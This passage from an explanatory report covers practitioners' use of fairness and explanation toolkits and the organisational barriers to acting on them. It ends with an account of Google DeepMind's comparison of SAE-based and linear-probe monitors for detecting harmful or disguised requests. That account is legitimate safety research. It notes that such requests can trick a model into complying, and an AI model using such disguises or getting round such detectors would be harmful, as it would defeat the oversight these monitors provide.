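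The other two studies are more open to the objection. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* criticises Lee and Singh for relying on people's recollections and opinions instead of having them use a toolkit on a realistic task. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what participants said they did, and that observation might have shown something different. Their participants described specific episodes, which are harder to get wrong than a general opinion, but people who agree to talk about evaluation may care about it more than their colleagues do.

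Practitioners working on different products made similar complaints over several years, so the mismatches are probably real. The studies aren't fully independent, since Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research worked on both the 2019 study and the one by Harvey and colleagues. They are much better evidence of why practitioners rejected a tool than of what they would adopt instead. None of the four studies tested whether a team given the tool it had asked for was still using it months later. Other researchers have come closer by watching practitioners work with existing toolkits or by designing new tools with them.

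## What happens when practitioners try the tools?

Several groups of researchers have given practitioners a tool and a task and watched them work. The practitioners usually got a result once the researchers had helped with setup. Many then misread the result or accepted it without asking what it meant, and some were confident enough to call the model ready for release.

Three of the studies are about fairness toolkits. For *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), 20 practitioners used toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, then gave their views in a survey and interviews. In the 2022 toolkit study, practitioners thought aloud while learning and trying to use a toolkit, and the researchers then ran an anonymous survey to see how general the observations were. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, gives the most detailed account.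 They asked 30 practitioners to look into building a model for a hospital to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Eleven participants already knew Fairlearn and nine knew AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness, so after the first task they got a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second, similar task for a health insurer.

The other two studies are about explanation methods. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation charts and then surveyed 197 more. Kaur later led a different team in a controlled experiment.

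### Finding a tool and fitting it to the data

These studies can't show much about how people find a tool, because the researchers supplied it. But Balayn and colleagues asked what makes practitioners adopt one toolkit over another. The answers were mostly about convenience: whether the toolkit works with existing code, how often it is maintained, and how long it takes to learn. Some practitioners said they chose Fairlearn because it was compatible with their code, and others said they chose AI Fairness 360 for the same reason. Often they knew only one of the two, so they may have kept the first one they came across.

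Practitioners next have to make the tool work on their own problem. Balayn and colleagues summarise earlier studies of toolkit use, which found that participants often redefined their modelling task inappropriately to suit the tool. For example, a hospital might want to predict how many days each patient will stay, but the fairness measures its data scientist has found need a yes-or-no prediction. The data scientist therefore relabels every stay as either "over seven days" or "seven days or less". If the model then predicts 10 days for patients in one group who really stay 14, the toolkit counts the prediction as correct because both numbers are over seven, and the hospital runs short of beds for those patients.

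Even the researchers had trouble fitting a tool to a model. Kaur and colleagues wanted to compare two explanation tools on the same model, but running SHAP on that model would have taken too much computation, so they trained a different kind of model to use with SHAP.

Participants didn't have to do most of this work. Balayn and colleagues cleaned the data beforehand and provided ready-made code snippets, and Kaur and colleagues gave people a notebook with the data, model and tool already loaded. A product team would have to do all of that without help, so the studies probably understate how many people give up before they see a result.

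### Choosing a metric

Once a fairness toolkit is running, its user has to decide which measure to rely on, and two reasonable measures can give conflicting results even for a model that makes no mistakes.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, meaning they would repay. Another 100 applicants are from group B, of whom 20 are qualified. The model approves exactly the qualified applicants.

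| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 | |
| Approved | 50 | 20 | |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified who get approved) | 50/50 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% | Equal, so the model passes |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants who get approved) | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% | 20/50 = 0.4, so the model fails |

The first comparison is the equal-opportunity measure, and the second is disparate impact. A common rule of thumb, from US hiring guidelines, is that the ratio of selection rates should be at least 0.8.

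The lender could raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving 20 more people from group B, but none of them would be qualified. It could also cut approvals in group A to 25, which gives 20/25 = 0.8, but then it would turn down half of the qualified applicants in group A and the model would fail the first measure. With these numbers, no model can pass both measures unless it approves some people who aren't expected to repay.

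The toolkit can't show which result to go by, because that depends on facts about lending that aren't in the data. If the lender's records of who repays are sound, the first measure is a reasonable guide. But if the lender has always charged group B higher interest, and more of its members fell behind as a result, then "qualified" partly reflects the lender's own past treatment of the group. This wouldn't show up in equal true positive rates. The data scientist would have to learn it from someone who knows the history of the loans.

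In the study by Balayn and colleagues, 12 of the 30 participants never got to that question. They applied every metric the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the case, and they called a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. Someone who evaluates the lender's model this way will get one pass and one fail, and can report the result for whichever metric they happened to pick.

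### Reading the output

Explanation methods don't require users to choose between definitions of fairness, but users still have to interpret the charts. To test whether people could do this, Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up in everyday work, then built those problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000.

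One fault imitated a bad way of filling in missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average for the whole dataset. The model learned that being exactly 38 goes with a high income, and the chart for age had a sharp spike there. Of the 11 participants, all from one large technology company, five used SHAP and six used a *generalised additive model* (GAM), a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a chart can show each contribution directly.

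Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One of the others noticed it and couldn't explain it, but decided that the chart was clear and that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the average ages and was reassured when the result agreed with SHAP, though both were based on the same corrupted data. Just one person noticed that three categories of government worker were the same category under different names. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

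The survey tested understanding more directly by asking people what the axes stood for. In each type of chart, one axis was a score, such as how much an input raised or lowered the prediction. No more than 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe that axis for any type of chart, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category.

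People trusted the tools partly for social reasons. Several participants in the sessions assumed that a popular, publicly available package must be doing something right. Popularity is often a sensible basis for choosing software, but it can't show whether a particular person has read a SHAP chart correctly.

The 2020 study couldn't test whether people would have done better without the charts, because everyone had them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They randomly divided 119 practitioners into five groups and gave each person five multiple-choice questions about an income model based on the same census data. One group had no explanation tool and had to write or find any code it needed, with some help from links and hints. Two groups had fixed charts, from a GAM or from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation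 Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users edit a person's details and watch the prediction change.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time for the questions | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 |

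The scores of the four groups with tools are even worse than they look, because random guessing would average 40%. Each question had five possible answers, and the researchers counted two as correct.

The researchers attribute the result to *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. A chart makes one answer look obvious, and people accept it. Participants without a tool read more documentation and wrote more code, so they had to think about the data to reach an answer.

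The size of the drop depends heavily on the test. For every question, the researchers wrote one wrong answer that would look right to someone glancing at the charts, and the group without a tool saw fewer charts. The questions are therefore a good test of whether charts can mislead people, but a poor guide to how often they do in ordinary work. Participants were also paid the same regardless of how well they did. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dismiss because it was the same for all four tools. It also complicates the usual worry about unused tools, because a team that stops using a tool its members can't read may be making better decisions without it.

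### Acting on the result

Kaur and colleagues asked the survey respondents how ready the model was for deployment. About two thirds rated it above neutral, despite the planted faults and the 25-year-old data.

Half of the respondents saw charts in which the researchers had deliberately rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready to deploy as everyone else did. In written answers, many relied on intuition from earlier projects or on accuracy figures that looked good.

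Nobody was going to release this model, and people may be more careful when their own product is at stake. Even so, the finding suggests that people may not get from level 4, reading a result, to level 5, choosing differently because of it, since they can look at a chart, doubt it, and still make the same decision.

Fairness toolkits seem to have more influence. *Towards Fairness in Practice* found that they had a very strong effect on its 20 participants' decisions, but that their presentation of results needed much improvement. This combination is risky because many of Balayn's participants picked metrics arbitrarily.

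Some practitioners understood a result and still couldn't act on it. Participants often told Balayn and colleagues that they could point out harms but that whoever had asked for the model had the final say on deployment. Others doubted the remedies. Some toolkits can correct a gap between groups by changing some of the model's outputs after the model has produced them. One participant expected the public to object if a company admitted to doing this, because the company would seem to be adding bias on purpose.

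### Explaining it to colleagues

Practitioners who know a tool best often use it to communicate with people unfamiliar with it. Participants with toolkit experience told Balayn and colleagues that they valued toolkits mainly for saving time and for communicating with others. One said that toolkits let business colleagues, who can't write code, connect with the topic.

An explanation is useful if the person giving it has read the result correctly. Kaur and colleagues asked their survey respondents how they would convince a customer that the model was or wasn't the right one to deploy. Some would have asked the customer to trust their judgement, and others built a story out of the charts. One respondent, whose charts were scrambled, reasoned that a white, married, college-educated person with a full-time job would have a high income, and found that this made "actual sense". The story was plausible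 because it matched what the respondent already believed about income, and the chart only made it look as if there was evidence for it. A customer who had never seen the data would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

A minority of practitioners used the tools as their designers intended, to look for things that needed closer checking. When asked about the customer, they tended to argue against deployment.

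Even someone who reads a model's explanation accurately has to decide how much to leave out when passing it on. In *Gamut* (2019), researchers built an interactive system for exploring GAMs and watched professional data scientists use it. The data scientists adapted their explanations to the audience and often had to leave out detail to keep them simple. For example, a product manager with five minutes might hear that age is the third most important input, but not about an odd spike in the chart at age 38 that ought to affect the launch.

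### How a toolkit can both help and harm

Balayn and colleagues call fairness toolkits a double-edged sword. The benefit was clearest among the ten people who were new to fairness. On the first task, they didn't naturally ask whether the model's outputs might be unfair. On the second, after the tutorial, they discussed unfair outputs, weighed fairness metrics against accuracy and started to think about remedies, though sometimes only superficially. One participant said that seeing the toolkit work had made them realise bias could arise anywhere, not just in the dataset.

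The harm was also most common among newcomers. Six of the ten took the toolkit at face value, compared with four of the nine with somewhat more experience and two of the 11 with the most. More than half of the experienced participants raised this danger themselves, worrying that toolkits narrow people's idea of fairness to whatever the software can measure. One said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

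These findings are compatible, because the benefit and the harm come at different points in the work. A toolkit can remind someone to ask whether a model is fair, then give them a number that lets them stop asking. A newcomer at the lender who would otherwise have ignored fairness might use a toolkit to compute the true positive rates, find them equal and write "passed fairness check" in the project file. The model is unchanged, but the next reviewer may assume that somebody has looked into its fairness, and may not look again. If the newcomer goes on to ask why the selection rates differ so much, the same toolkit has done some good.

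The toolkits had no visible effect on whether people considered wider questions about harm, such as whether a hospital should use a model for this purpose at all. The researchers had wondered whether using a toolkit would make people forget these questions, because toolkits don't cover them.

It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the toolkit. No group did both tasks without a tutorial, so practice and the interviewer's questions may have contributed. One newcomer said the conversation had changed their view of the harms more than the toolkit had. Many participants also came through the toolkits' chat channels or the researchers' contacts, and they typically volunteered because they wanted to learn about the subject. Box-ticking could well be more common among people who are less interested and have a deadline to meet.

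### Would training help?

Short written instructions don't seem to be enough. In both parts of the 2020 study, participants had a tutorial that explained how the tool worked and what its charts showed, but most still couldn't say what the score axis meant.

Courses have had mixed results. Four of Balayn's participants mentioned machine-learning ethics courses that had introduced toolkits, and none brought up any harm during the interview. One participant who had trained on worked cases identified several harms. Discussion looks more promising. Half of the people who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. All ten who had spent more time with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case.

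Those groups are very small, and nobody assigned people to them at random. Someone who goes to workshops on AI ethics may have been thoughtful about fairness beforehand. The interviews provide slightly better evidence, because the same people changed during a single session. When the interviewer asked what a particular choice of metric would mean in a specific case, participants started to reflect on choices they had previously made without comment. A colleague who asks such questions in a project review could perhaps have the same effect, though Balayn and colleagues didn't test this.

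Teaching can also leave people with misconceptions. Some participants had taken in the popular advice to put data quality first and concluded that a model's design couldn't create unfairness. Some newcomers understood "bias" only in the statistical sense, such as a blood-pressure machine that always reads a little high, and didn't connect it with how groups are treated.

The evidence conflicts on whether general experience with machine learning can substitute for training. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience made no difference to whether people settled for a good-enough answer, although those who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer that only looked right. The survey measured whether people could read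 a value off a chart, such as which input ranked third, while participants in the experiment had to draw conclusions about the model. Experience may help more with reading charts than with drawing conclusions from them.

The review by Deng and colleagues lists limited training among the barriers that persist despite the spread of toolkits. More training is probably worthwhile, but a course that only teaches people to run the software could produce more of the box-ticking that Balayn and colleagues saw.

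### Would better design help?

In the 2020 survey, people who used GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. But this advantage almost disappeared in the 2024 experiment, where the GAM group got 44% of the answers right and the SHAP group 42%. Clearer charts may help people find a number without helping them notice that something is wrong with the model.

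Participants in the 2024 study found the interactive tools harder to use than the fixed charts, asked for more hints, and were no more accurate. The researchers had expected the interactive tools to do better, because people who can explore a model might think about it more carefully. Some participants complained about the number of colours, words and buttons, and some used the tools only to confirm what they already assumed. This is evidence against the two products tested more than against interaction in general, but both products, from Microsoft and Google, are available to practitioners.

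Warnings are another obvious remedy. Balayn and colleagues suggest pop-up warnings, checks that make users stop and consider possible harms, and training before first use. They admit that Fairlearn already contains warnings and that practitioners don't always pay attention to them. Users could also answer a compulsory question about harms without thinking about it. *Towards Fairness in Practice* offers designers a rubric for judging toolkits, but a toolkit could have every listed feature and still leave the lender's data scientist unsure whether to believe the test the model passed or the one it failed.

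The group that had no explanation tool did best, though its members had to make a moderate effort. Across the whole experiment, people who were less confident in their answers and more suspicious of the data also tended to be more accurate. Kaur and colleagues therefore propose tools that make users do some work, such as forming a question or writing some code, before they see a chart. In the lender's case, a toolkit could have users define "qualified" and say where the records came from before it displayed any metric.

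None of these studies tested a tool that slows people down enough to make them accurate, and fewer practitioners might adopt one. The group without a tool spent nearly 20 minutes on questions that the others finished in under five, and practitioners say they choose toolkits partly for being quick to learn.

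## How do deadlines, staffing and incentives affect use?

Participants in those experiments had no launch deadline and no manager waiting for the product. At a company, employees have to find time to run a tool, and someone has to be willing to act on the result. Practitioners often say that neither happens reliably because building and launching products takes priority.

Deng and colleagues consider this barrier perhaps the most salient, and more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed mention it. That count shows how common the complaint is, but not how much the barrier matters compared with others. The reviewers also count more than 120 papers that found a lack of expertise, so at least 81 papers must report both problems. Many of the people interviewed do this work themselves and may overstate the problem, since most people think their own work deserves more staff and money.

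"Low priority" can refer to three problems. A team may have no time to run a tool. It may have the time but get no reward for running it. Or someone may run the tool and find a fault but have no authority to change the product. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Hiring more people would help a team that has no time, but not a specialist whose findings the product manager can ignore.

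### Whom the researchers interviewed

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations in late 2019. The researchers found some of them by asking participants to recommend others. The interviewees worked in engineering, law, policy, product management and several other fields, and all did some responsible-AI work that affected real products. Fourteen did this work alone rather than in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs.

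Common complaints were that nobody was clearly accountable for the work, that the usual performance measures didn't capture it, and that organisations acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. A few organisations had begun to review products for problems in advance.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It's hard to tell which way this biases the results. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to have signed non-disclosure agreements.

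In a more recent Swiss study, *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people between June and September 2024 and then held a workshop with 13. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI work and underestimated how long it would take. Responsibility was usually spread across legal, IT and digital-responsibility staff, with little involvement from top management.

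This was a small pilot, and some interviewees worked for ethics consultancies or a compliance provider, which have a commercial reason to say that companies spend too little. Still, the interviewees described much the same problems that the mostly American practitioners had described five years earlier.

### No time

In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible-AI staff had to work within timetables and budgets set by model developers or product teams. This often left them too little time for a proper evaluation, so they checked for bias only superficially.

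Companies also have too few people working on responsible AI. They tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to the core model first, and they employ especially few designers, user researchers and policy specialists for responsible-AI work. Even senior people who do this work themselves often spend their hiring budget on product development. The few people doing it take on tasks outside their formal roles, which several studies link to burnout. Papers from 2024 and 2025 describe more dedicated jobs, but the staffing gap remains large.

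Product teams were mostly friendly towards the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, but resisted advice that would delay a launch. One former employee of a large technology company described the usual response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams also tended to ask for advice late, often after they had trained the model. Ethics staff had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage.

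The timing of a review affects how much work it takes to act on the findings. In a hypothetical case, a lender spends 20 weeks building a loan model, and its data includes very few applicants under 25. A reviewer who notices this in week 3 can ask for more data while the team is still collecting it, but in week 19 the same request would also mean retraining the model and missing the launch. The review takes the same few hours in both cases, so the team's lack of time is partly a result of when it asked for the review.

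Start-ups can most credibly say they are short of time. According to Deng and colleagues, people at small companies recognise the value of testing for bias but are under pressure to keep the business alive and have no specialist team to help them. *Responsible AI Practices*, a literature review by Ruster, cites a study in which start-up developers set aside their ethical concerns because they were only "developing a prototype". Early versions tend to shape the final product, so this reasoning holds only if the company discards the prototype.

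Lack of time is a less convincing explanation at large companies. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommender systems, which choose what to show each user of a shop or social network. They worked at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year, yet they too struggled to make time for fairness work. A company of that size can usually afford a few more weeks of an engineer's time, so if its engineers have no time for fairness, someone has probably decided that they should spend it on other work.

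How much practitioners complain about time may also depend on the question. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects covered 23 countries, for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. When asked what made fairness difficult, 12 described data problems, such as too few examples of some groups, and only one named a lack of time. But when discussing trade-offs with other project goals, the researchers found that fairness often lost out to deadlines, model performance and missing features. Perhaps practitioners are so used to deadlines that they don't think of them as a fairness problem. Many participants also had research jobs, where launch dates may matter less.

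### No reward

A manager who skips an audit may be making a sensible choice, given what the company rewards. Suppose an audit of a loan model costs the product team $30,000 and has a 2% chance of preventing a $10 million loss from lawsuits and departing customers. If the loss happens, the team bears only 5% of it, through a smaller budget and lower bonuses. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

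| | Company as a whole | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audit | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of the loss it would bear | 100% | 5% |
| Expected saving | 2% × $10,000,000 = $200,000 | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 |
| Expected result of auditing | $170,000 gain | $20,000 loss |

The team skips the audit, although the company would expect to gain $170,000 from it. The audit would cover its cost for the team only if the team bore at least 15% of the loss ($30,000 ÷ $200,000).

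Paying for the audit from a central company budget might not be enough. If the audit delays the launch by two weeks and the delay costs the team $15,000 in bonuses, the team still expects a net loss of $5,000. A better or cheaper tool has the same limitation, because it reduces the cost of the audit but gives the team little reason to want one.

Skipping an audit can make financial sense even without bad incentives. If the chance of preventing the loss were 0.2% instead of 2%, the company would expect to save only $20,000, less than the $30,000 the audit costs, and both the company and the team would be right to skip it. This calculation leaves out any harm to loan applicants that never costs the company money. Counting that harm could make the audit worthwhile, but neither the team nor the company has a financial reason to count it.

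Companies rarely know how much money they would lose by not slowing a product down. A doctoral student who had interned at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find evidence for slowing down a product that depended on user engagement. He had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it. He never saw evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems weren't set up to produce it. The company could measure the engagement it would lose by slowing the product, so by default it carried on.

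The practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed were most commonly judged on work that brought in revenue. People on product teams often had to measure the value of responsible-AI work in clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. Some thought such ill-fitting measures did more harm than having none. People who volunteered for this work had trouble explaining their achievements in performance reviews, and some had risked promotion to investigate models that were about to launch.

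At the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, teams worked towards a few headline "North Star" metrics, and employees' promotions depended on improving them. One participant who worked on trust and safety was advised early on to get the chief executive to include fairness among these metrics, which "would have just changed everything". Another obstacle was the belief that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. The same participant often heard this worry from product teams but hadn't seen it come true.

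Poor incentives can also lead people to work against a check. One person interviewed by Viganò and colleagues said that a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around any check that threatened it. The interviewee was speculating, but this is the behavior we would expect from the lender example. A team that expects to lose $20,000 from an audit has a reason to choose the quickest audit that meets the requirement, or to describe its product so that the rules don't apply.

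The evidence that rewards matter is fairly specific, but most of it is people's explanations of their own and their colleagues' behaviour. None of these studies compared teams that had a fairness target with similar teams that didn't. The closest thing to such a comparison is how documentation has changed over time. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, few companies rewarded documentation and it was often missing. Where it now counts towards performance targets, people keep doing it even though it is laborious. Regulation and other things also changed over those years, so the targets may not be the only cause.

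### No authority

Ethics staff usually can't order a product team to do anything. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support one person at a time. Product managers control the money, staff and schedule, so an ethics specialist who wants a new dataset, or a few days of an engineer's time to run a fairness toolkit, may have to persuade the product manager to pay for it.

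Participants relied mostly on diplomacy. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was present when the results were shared. These methods sometimes work, but they depend on personal relationships. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, break up those relationships.

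Relying on persuasion also affects which products get checked. Ethics staff worked more closely with teams that cared about the issue and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or hostile, so the teams most likely to overlook a problem may get the least scrutiny. One director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and the company was well managed. Academics had criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias several times. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible-AI team. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team. The sample is far too small to give a rate, but it suggests that some ethics staff are unknown to the people they most need to persuade.

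Sometimes nobody knows who has the authority to act on a concern. One person Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that raising a new concern led to the question "Whose job is this?" A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. Other practitioners said people listened to their concerns because they were senior. When the researchers presented early findings at a machine-learning conference, several groups of attendees recommended that employees and oversight committees be able to veto an AI system.

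A veto could create a different incentive problem, because someone who gets blamed for a harmful launch but gets no credit for a successful one has a reason to block too much. Responsibility without the power to act is also hard on people. A participant who had started the ethics work at his previous company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he would have had to break the news if a product turned out just before launch to be harmful. He thought ethics staff in that position were often too junior to make such decisions, and he had no protection if he spoke up.

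Some of the best evidence about authority comes from people who had already found a problem. Ruster describes a 2023 study by David Gray Widder and colleagues in which software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist or set of principles, but often lacked the power to act on them. Some kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their job, feared other employers would blacklist them, or needed the job to keep a visa. A better tool for finding problems would have done little for these engineers. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure doesn't show how many recommendations were ignored or whether they were good.

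A lack of time mainly stops teams from trying a tool or running it routinely (levels 2 and 3 of the five levels of use). A lack of authority matters most at level 5, when a bad result ought to change the launch. A lack of reward can matter at any level because it influences both the engineer who decides whether to run the tool and the manager who decides whether to delay the launch.

A company could find out which problem it has by removing one at a time. It could give a team two free weeks before a launch. If the team uses them to add features, time wasn't the main obstacle. It could also have a central group run the audit, without using the team's time or budget, and send the results to the product manager. If the results are bad and the launch goes ahead unchanged, either the manager has no reason to act on them or the people who want to act can't. None of the studies described here included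 a test like this.

### When companies do pay

Companies do fund this work when customers or regulations call for it. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining model outputs gained support once customers showed they wanted it, and others in which practitioners used existing or expected regulation to get a budget. In the lender example, if a customer won't sign a contract without an audit, the product team can see a large and immediate saving from doing one. So this work is a low priority because companies expect to gain little from it, and that expectation can change.

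The prospect of regulation can also encourage delay. Some of the people Viganò and colleagues interviewed found the European Union's AI Act vague and didn't know whether Switzerland would adopt its own version. One said that people, especially in Switzerland, tend to wait and see what others do. The researchers suggest that uncertainty about the rules may contribute to this tendency.

Fear of bad publicity is a common motive too. Some of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed won support by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a fault before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch.

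Work done for reputation may turn into public relations. Deng and colleagues cite studies that describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for appearances, without addressing the underlying harms. Many practitioners in the reviewed papers also expected arguments based on profit to produce superficial compliance. Ali and colleagues consider "ethics washing" too simple a description, because ethics staff sometimes get products changed, even at companies that give them little support.

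A company that acts only to protect its reputation may still do useful work, but its strongest incentive is to look for harms that outsiders could discover. A journalist can test an image search for "CEO" in a few minutes and publish the results. A loan model that wrongly turns down applicants from a small town is much harder to expose, because each applicant sees only one decision.

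## Why has interpretability research produced few tools that beat simpler methods?

Even a team with enough time, money and authority has no reason to use a tool if a simpler method works better. In interpretability, that simpler method, or *baseline*, may be a written instruction to the model, some extra training or a small classifier. For years, researchers seldom compared their tools with such baselines. When several groups made the comparison around 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken up much of the field's effort, usually performed worse. Probes did well, but they are among the simplest tools in the field, and some researchers don't count them as interpretability.

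### What would make the research useful?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by what it lets people do. They call work *actionable* if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that someone wouldn't have made without the insight. This is close to decision use, the fifth of the five levels, but it also covers decisions made long before a release, such as which training data to remove.

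Interpretability work can be rated on two dimensions of actionability. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers describe the action their work supports. *Validation* is how good the evidence is that the action works.

Suppose researchers find features that are active when a model invents a reference. If they write only that this "could inform work on reliability", the proposed use is neither concrete nor validated. If they propose showing users a warning whenever those features are strongly active, the use is concrete but untested. It is both concrete and validated if they try the warning on 1,000 real answers and find that it catches more invented references than asking the model to check its own work. The comparison matters because a company could ask the model to check its work without knowing anything about features.

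### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether SAEs were useful for a task that people outside the field would care about, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A request counted as harmful even if its wording tricked the model into complying.

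All the detectors used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. An ordinary *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. The SAE versions first used the SAE to turn the activations into features, then applied the probe to only one or a few of those features.

The team expected the SAE versions to work better under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a tool and the data it is used on. An ordinary probe can pick up any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. If the harmful requests in the training data all happen to be short, the probe may learn to detect short requests and miss long harmful ones. A probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less prone to this error.

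The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on another 1,014 of the same kind. They then tested them on 3,850 examples drawn from other datasets, with disguises that hadn't appeared in training. Some examples only looked harmful. In the training data, a user might ask how many words a harmful passage contained, while in the new data a user might ask for the passage in capital letters.

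| Detector | Examples like the training data | New kind of example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training data itself | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Close to perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Each number is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

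The SAEs' training data had not included the model's side of real conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage. The team therefore trained them further on chat data (*fine-tuning*), but this closed only about half the gap.

The reason may be that the SAE loses some of the information a probe needs. An SAE can turn its features back into an approximate copy of the original activations. When the researchers trained a linear probe on this copy, it did almost as well as before on familiar examples, but its score fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

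The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They said this experiment alone wouldn't have justified the change. Other groups had also got disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge, and the few successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team still expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

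They were also surprised by how well the ordinary probes had done. They expected developers to find many uses for probes as monitors that need little compute, and Google has since run probes in Gemini.

### What the test leaves open

This test covered one concept in one model, and the ordinary probe's score left almost no room for an SAE to improve on it. A task on which ordinary probes made many mistakes would have been a better test of whether SAEs can outperform them, although a company that already has a near-perfect detector has little use for another.

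Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in a reply to the post that the experiment didn't test the main claims people make for SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people can understand, a detector using a few of those concepts might not work any better on new data. Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features the detector uses, based on their understanding of those features.

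A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if they fail where linear probes succeed. That reply is convincing for someone choosing a tool. Marks's argument is stronger on what the result implies about SAEs as a way of understanding models. The DeepMind researchers themselves came to doubt that even an ideal SAE would have beaten the probes, partly because the model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts.

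Marks also argued that a probe isn't an interpretability method if people use it only to sort inputs and never examine what it has learned. On that view, the experiment counts against interpretability in general. If probes do count as interpretability, as they do in the survey by Barez and colleagues, one interpretability tool beat another. The distinction matters little in practice to a company that wants a detector, but it changes how successful the field looks.

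SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the experiment's data. When they looked at which features best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that all the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. A detector could have scored well by checking for question marks, but it would have failed on harmful requests phrased as questions.

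The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to SAEs, and the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. But Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have managed without an SAE, citing another group that found similar errors by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

### Steering a model compared with asking it

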